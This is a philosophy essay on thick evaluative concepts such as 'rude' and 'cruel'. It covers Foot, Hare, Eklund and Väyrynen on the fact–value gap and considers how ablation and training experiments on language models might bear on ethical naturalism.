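Foot's earlier work contains the most direct attempt to get from description to evaluation by way of a thick concept. In *Moral Arguments* (1958), Foot objects to the idea that any moral argument may break down because each side decides for itself which facts count. Stevenson had treated moral reasons as beliefs that happen to cause certain attitudes, and Hare had traced every moral argument to a principle that one person asserts and another may deny. Foot calls the result a "private enterprise theory"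 of moral criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* treats her attack on these non-cognitivist accounts as the start of her naturalism.

Her counterexample is "rude". The word expresses disapproval, so philosophers count it as evaluative, but speakers can't apply it to whatever they like. Foot thinks it is correct for behaviour that causes offence by indicating lack of respect, such as keeping one's hat on in someone else's house. She therefore considers this inference:

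O: The act causes offence by indicating lack of respect.

R: So the act is rude.

Suppose a man accepts O and denies R. Asked what he does consider rude, he says that it is rude to walk slowly up to a front door, though he doesn't think this offends anybody. Foot says that he is no longer using the concept of rudeness, rather than holding strange views about it. Similarly, someone who says he is sitting on a pile of hay, and offers as evidence that it has four wooden legs and a hard back, isn't using the concept of hay. The first man couldn't even apologise for his own slow walking, since he would have to admit that it had caused no offence.

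Foot concludes that an evaluative statement can follow from a non-evaluative one. She suspects that moral words are tied to harm and benefit much as "rude" is tied to offence. She doesn't think a rule against looking at hedgehogs by moonlight would be a moral principle if the people who insisted on it admitted that it was completely pointless.

Hare replied by comparing "rude" to a slur, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument using "Kraut". If O entails R, then by the same reasoning "He is a native of Germany" entails "He is a Kraut". Since "Kraut" expresses contempt, anyone who accepts that a man is German would be logically required to despise him, which is absurd. Hare thinks both inferences fail because the evaluation is detachable, meaning that one can state the same fact without it. People who don't share the contempt say "German", and people who don't share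 the disapproval could say "rude" in a special tone of voice, or invent a neutral word for behaviour that offends in this way.

Slurs may work differently from thick words, so later philosophers have used "lewd" instead:

1. The act is an overt sexual display.
2. So the act is lewd.
3. So the act is bad in a certain way.

Many people accept the first statement about a dance or a film and reject the third without contradicting themselves, so at least one of the two steps must fail. The example doesn't show which, and neither does Hare's. To refute Foot, Hare would need a case where O is true and R is false, but he has only people who won't say R. Both encyclopedias compare them to someone who dislikes the word "prune" and won't use it, even though she is eating prunes.

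Foot herself says the two refusals are different. A person who won't call anything rude is rejecting a whole practice of praise and blame, and arguments with him about etiquette would "not so much break down as never begin". Eklund thinks this concession doesn't help her, because if the inference is valid and rude acts are bad, then the act is bad whether or not the man is willing to discuss etiquette.

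### What the derivation would need

The inference from O to R crosses from "is" to "ought" only if four things are true.

1. O contains no evaluation.
2. O entails R because of what "rude" means.
3. R says that the act is bad, and doesn't merely convey it.
4. The badness in question counts against doing the act.

As Eklund points out, "causes offence" in the first condition can mean two things. If it means that somebody is in fact offended, the inference fails, because a bigot may feel offended and slighted when a foreigner sits down beside him on a bus, though the foreigner isn't rude. If it means that somebody is justifiably offended, the inference works better, but "justifiably" is evaluative. A detailed description of one especially rude act might still be enough to infer that it was rude, even if no general description is. *On Eklund on Foot* (2024) adds that it is unclear what Foot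 means by "descriptive", and that Eklund has presented her view correctly only if she means "non-evaluative".

A perfect match between rude acts and some description would not be enough to show that the second condition holds, because the match might not be part of what "rude" means, just as the match between water and H₂O is not part of what "water" means. An experiment that only compares which acts fall under two labels cannot distinguish such a match from an entailment.

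Väyrynen denies the third condition, since he thinks speakers convey the verdict by using the word. On an intermediate view, a linguistic convention attaches the evaluation to "rude", but the evaluation is not part of the proposition the sentence expresses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot would on that view have closed a gap between two kinds of sentence but not the gap between two kinds of thought.

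The fourth condition matters because it is easy for something to be bad "in a way". Eklund (2014), in *Thickness and Evaluation*, a review of Väyrynen's book on thick words, points out that being good for achieving the aims of Nazism doesn't give a thing any real goodness. Even if rude acts are bad in some respect, it doesn't follow that nobody ought to do them. Foot sets aside the occasions when a little rudeness is appropriate, so her inference could at most establish a consideration against the act.

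Experiments on networks could bear on the first and third conditions. If a model trained without any evaluative language learned to apply a substitute for "rude" correctly, that would be evidence that some description without evaluation is enough to apply the concept. If ablating a model's disapproval left its use of "rude" intact, Hare could point to an apparent example of detachment instead of having to imagine a neutral word.

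### One property, two concepts

All of this concerns concepts and words, while naturalism is a claim about facts and properties. Eklund's review of Väyrynen emphasizes this difference. The concepts *water* and *H₂O* are distinct, though they pick out the same stuff. Only the meaning of "H₂O" implies that this stuff contains hydrogen, so analyzing the concept *water* would never have revealed what water is made of.

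We might be unable to separate description from evaluation in the concept *cruel*, even if a psychologist could pick out the property of being cruel in plain descriptive terms. Conversely, cruelty might be bad by its very nature even if Väyrynen is right that the meaning of the word "cruel" includes no overall verdict. Eklund complains that arguments about the gap between fact and value often confuse questions about representations with questions about properties, and that Väyrynen's book deals only with representations.

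Eklund describes a further possibility that bears on language models, although he doesn't mention them. Perhaps people can notice lewdness only if they have a certain outlook on sex. Others could still use the word "lewd" to refer to it, at second hand, just as someone who overhears the name "Bob" can talk about Bob without having met him. A language model that learned "lewd" from people's writing would be in the same position. Its word might refer to lewdness whatever its hidden states looked like, in which case analyzing those states would reveal little about lewdness.

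It is also hard to say what makes a property evaluative. Eklund rejects the test that a property such as cruelty is evaluative if whatever has it must be bad. Badness depends on the other facts, so anything that fits a complete, neutral description of an atrocity and its surroundings must also be bad. By this test, the neutral description would pick out an evaluative property.

Roberts contrasts the evaluative with the non-evaluative, rather than with the natural, for a related reason. An evaluative property might also be natural, and contrasting the evaluative with the natural would hide this possibility. Even if nobody can describe what cruel acts have in common without evaluating them, it doesn't follow that cruelty isn't natural.

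### Four possible results

If the objections to inferring a concept's structure from a network's can be met, experiments could answer two questions about *cruel*. Ablation might show whether the concept's evaluation can be separated from the rest of it. Training a model on text without evaluations might show whether the acts people call cruel share a non-evaluative pattern that a learner can pick up. The answers can combine in four ways.

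| View | Separable, with a pattern | Separable, no pattern | Inseparable, with a pattern | Inseparable, no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson | Gains | Loses | Gains | Loses |
| Reductive synthetic naturalism | Gains | Loses | Gains | Loses |
| Non-reductive synthetic naturalism | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Foot on "rude" | Loses | Loses | Gains | Open |
| Hare | Gains | Loses | Loses | Loses |
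| Blackburn | Turns into Hare's view | Gains | Loses | Loses |
| McDowell and Williams | Lose | Mixed | Mixed | Gain |
| Non-naturalism and error theory | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

If *cruel* turned out to be separable and to have a pattern, that wouldn't help decide between Jackson and Hare. Both expect a description to settle which acts are cruel, but they disagree about the evaluation. Jackson thinks that "bad" ascribes a natural property too, while Hare thinks that a speaker who uses it is condemning the act. Even a pattern for "bad" might not decide between them, because, as Väyrynen observes, some sophisticated non-cognitivists accept that an evaluative word can stand for a natural property as well as express an attitude.

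An error theorist could also accept this result. She would say that many acts are cruel in the descriptive sense, but that people are mistaken in thinking them bad. Non-naturalists could agree that there is a pattern without identifying it with anything moral. Väyrynen notes that Moore left room for the view that all and only good things share some natural feature, such as increasing utility, as long as nobody confuses that feature with goodness. The result would count against McDowell, who doubts that there is such a pattern, against Williams, who doubts that there are such parts, and against Foot, whose inference depends on an evaluation that speakers can't detach from "rude".

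If the evaluation in *cruel* were inseparable from the description but cruel acts still shared a non-evaluative pattern, the concept would resemble *water* before chemists discovered what water is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this combination consistent but uncharacteristic of inseparabilists. Reductive synthetic naturalists would welcome it, since they never expected to find the natural property by analysing the concept. Jackson could accept it too, because he defines all moral words together by their roles and doesn't need to split any one of them into a description and an evaluation.

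This is also the result Foot needs. Her inference requires a description sufficient for rudeness and an evaluation that speakers can't detach from the word. If both held, Hare's neutral substitute for "rude" would no longer express the same concept. Foot would still have to show that the description entails rudeness by its meaning and doesn't just coincide with it. McDowell would keep his claim that nobody can separate the concept into description and evaluation, but he would need a new explanation of why outsiders fail to master it.

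Suppose that researchers can separate the evaluation, but that no non-evaluative pattern covers the cruel acts. Inseparabilists about thick concepts would be wrong. Hare would also be wrong, because on his view the description alone settles where the word applies. The result would fit Burton's kind of view, on which the evaluation helps decide which instances of causing suffering count, and Blackburn's, on which the speaker's attitude does. McDowell would be right about evaluation in general, because a thin concept such as *bad* would determine which acts count as cruel without following any pattern that an outsider could learn.

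This result would only partly damage Jackson's view. He can still say that there is an endless list of the natural ways of being cruel, and that being on the list is a natural property. But he, Pettit and Smith argued that if there were only a list, people could never learn moral words from a limited number of examples. Väyrynen mentions another reply open to reductive naturalists, which is that ordinary usage groups the acts badly and people should revise it, as biologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish.

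McDowell and Williams expect the last possibility, an inseparable concept with no pattern. Hare would be wrong about both separability and the pattern. Other forms of non-cognitivism might still be tenable, since Roberts thinks that nobody can rule out in advance a version that denies that thick concepts have parts. It would be unclear whether Foot's view could still be right. No general description could replace O, but a detailed account of one rude act might still entail that it was rude.

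This result would not refute synthetic naturalism. Sturgeon already holds that a property can be natural even if only moral words pick it out. He can say that cruelty is a natural feature of people and institutions, that it has causes and effects (a prison warden's cruelty may explain a riot), and that "cruel" is our only word for it. A non-naturalist can't object that a property must lie outside nature if it has no non-moral name. The result poses little threat to neo-Aristotelians either, because whether human beings need to be able to trust one another doesn't depend on whether "cruel" has separate descriptive and evaluative parts. Separable evaluation would be more of a problem for them, since Foot doesn't think that a verdict on a living thing is something added to a description of it.

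### Shapelessness outside ethics

Philosophers have often argued against naturalism and non-cognitivism by appealing to shapelessness, the claim that no descriptive pattern unites the things an evaluative concept applies to. Väyrynen thinks shapelessness does little to undermine either view, and he supports this by comparing moral words with mental ones. Creatures with very different bodies might all be in pain. If so, there may be no physical similarity that all cases of pain share, and no way to list them without using the concept of pain.

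Few philosophers of mind would conclude from this alone that pain isn't part of the natural world. Functionalists say that pains share a role. Injuries tend to cause them, and they cause avoidance, whatever the creature is made of. Donald Davidson held that each mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. Both views are compatible with the shapelessness of the mental.

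Väyrynen argues that if shapelessness is common outside ethics, it is hard to see why it should have dramatic consequences only in ethics. If the shapelessness of moral words is special, its defenders have to show that it is. The outsider's trouble with *cruel* doesn't show this, since she would do just as badly with *painful*.

McDowell might reply that the consequences of shapelessness are dramatic everywhere. Väyrynen answers that anyone who says this must accept a very general quietism, on which each area of thought is judged only by its own standards. He thinks shapelessness shows at most that cruelty can't be reduced to something else.

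Reductive naturalists would still have to worry about that result. The comparison with pain also gives naturalists more to explain. A functionalist can say what role all pains share, so a naturalist who claims that cruelty is similarly natural should be able to say what cruel acts share that plays a comparable part. Foot would probably point to what cruelty does to people who depend on one another, and Boyd to the causes that keep our use of the word stable. Either answer might turn out to describe a pattern after all.

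### The premises an experiment could change

An argument from an experiment to naturalism would have to run roughly as follows:

1. Language models pick out the acts that people call cruel by some non-evaluative pattern, N.
2. People pick them out by the same pattern.
3. Most of what people call cruel really is cruel.
4. To be cruel is simply to fit N.

Researchers can test the first premise directly and can gather evidence for the second by comparing models with speakers on new cases. The third premise is less secure than it seems, because a network learns how people use a word, including their mistakes. It is fairly safe for *cruel*, but some people dispute it for *lewd* and *blasphemous*, and an error theorist rejects it for *bad*. The fourth premise is the naturalist's own thesis. A non-naturalist can accept the first three and say that N is only a reliable sign of cruelty.

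The opposite argument, against naturalism, has a similar weakness. Suppose that no model trained without evaluations ever learned to apply *cruel*, however much text it had. That would be evidence for shapelessness, but the argument also needs the premise that every natural property has a pattern someone could grasp without moral concepts. Reductive naturalists accept that premise, so the result would be a problem for them. Sturgeon rejects it, and the training runs could not show that he is wrong to reject it.

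Experiments could therefore make the most difference to disagreements about how competent speakers manage to use a word. Hare thinks we can remove the disapproval from "rude" without changing what the word applies to, and McDowell thinks nobody could master such a word from outside the evaluative outlook it expresses. Both claims have consequences for what a model can learn and what it can do after an ablation. Moore and Brink, by contrast, could agree about every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether the badness of cruelty is a natural fact.
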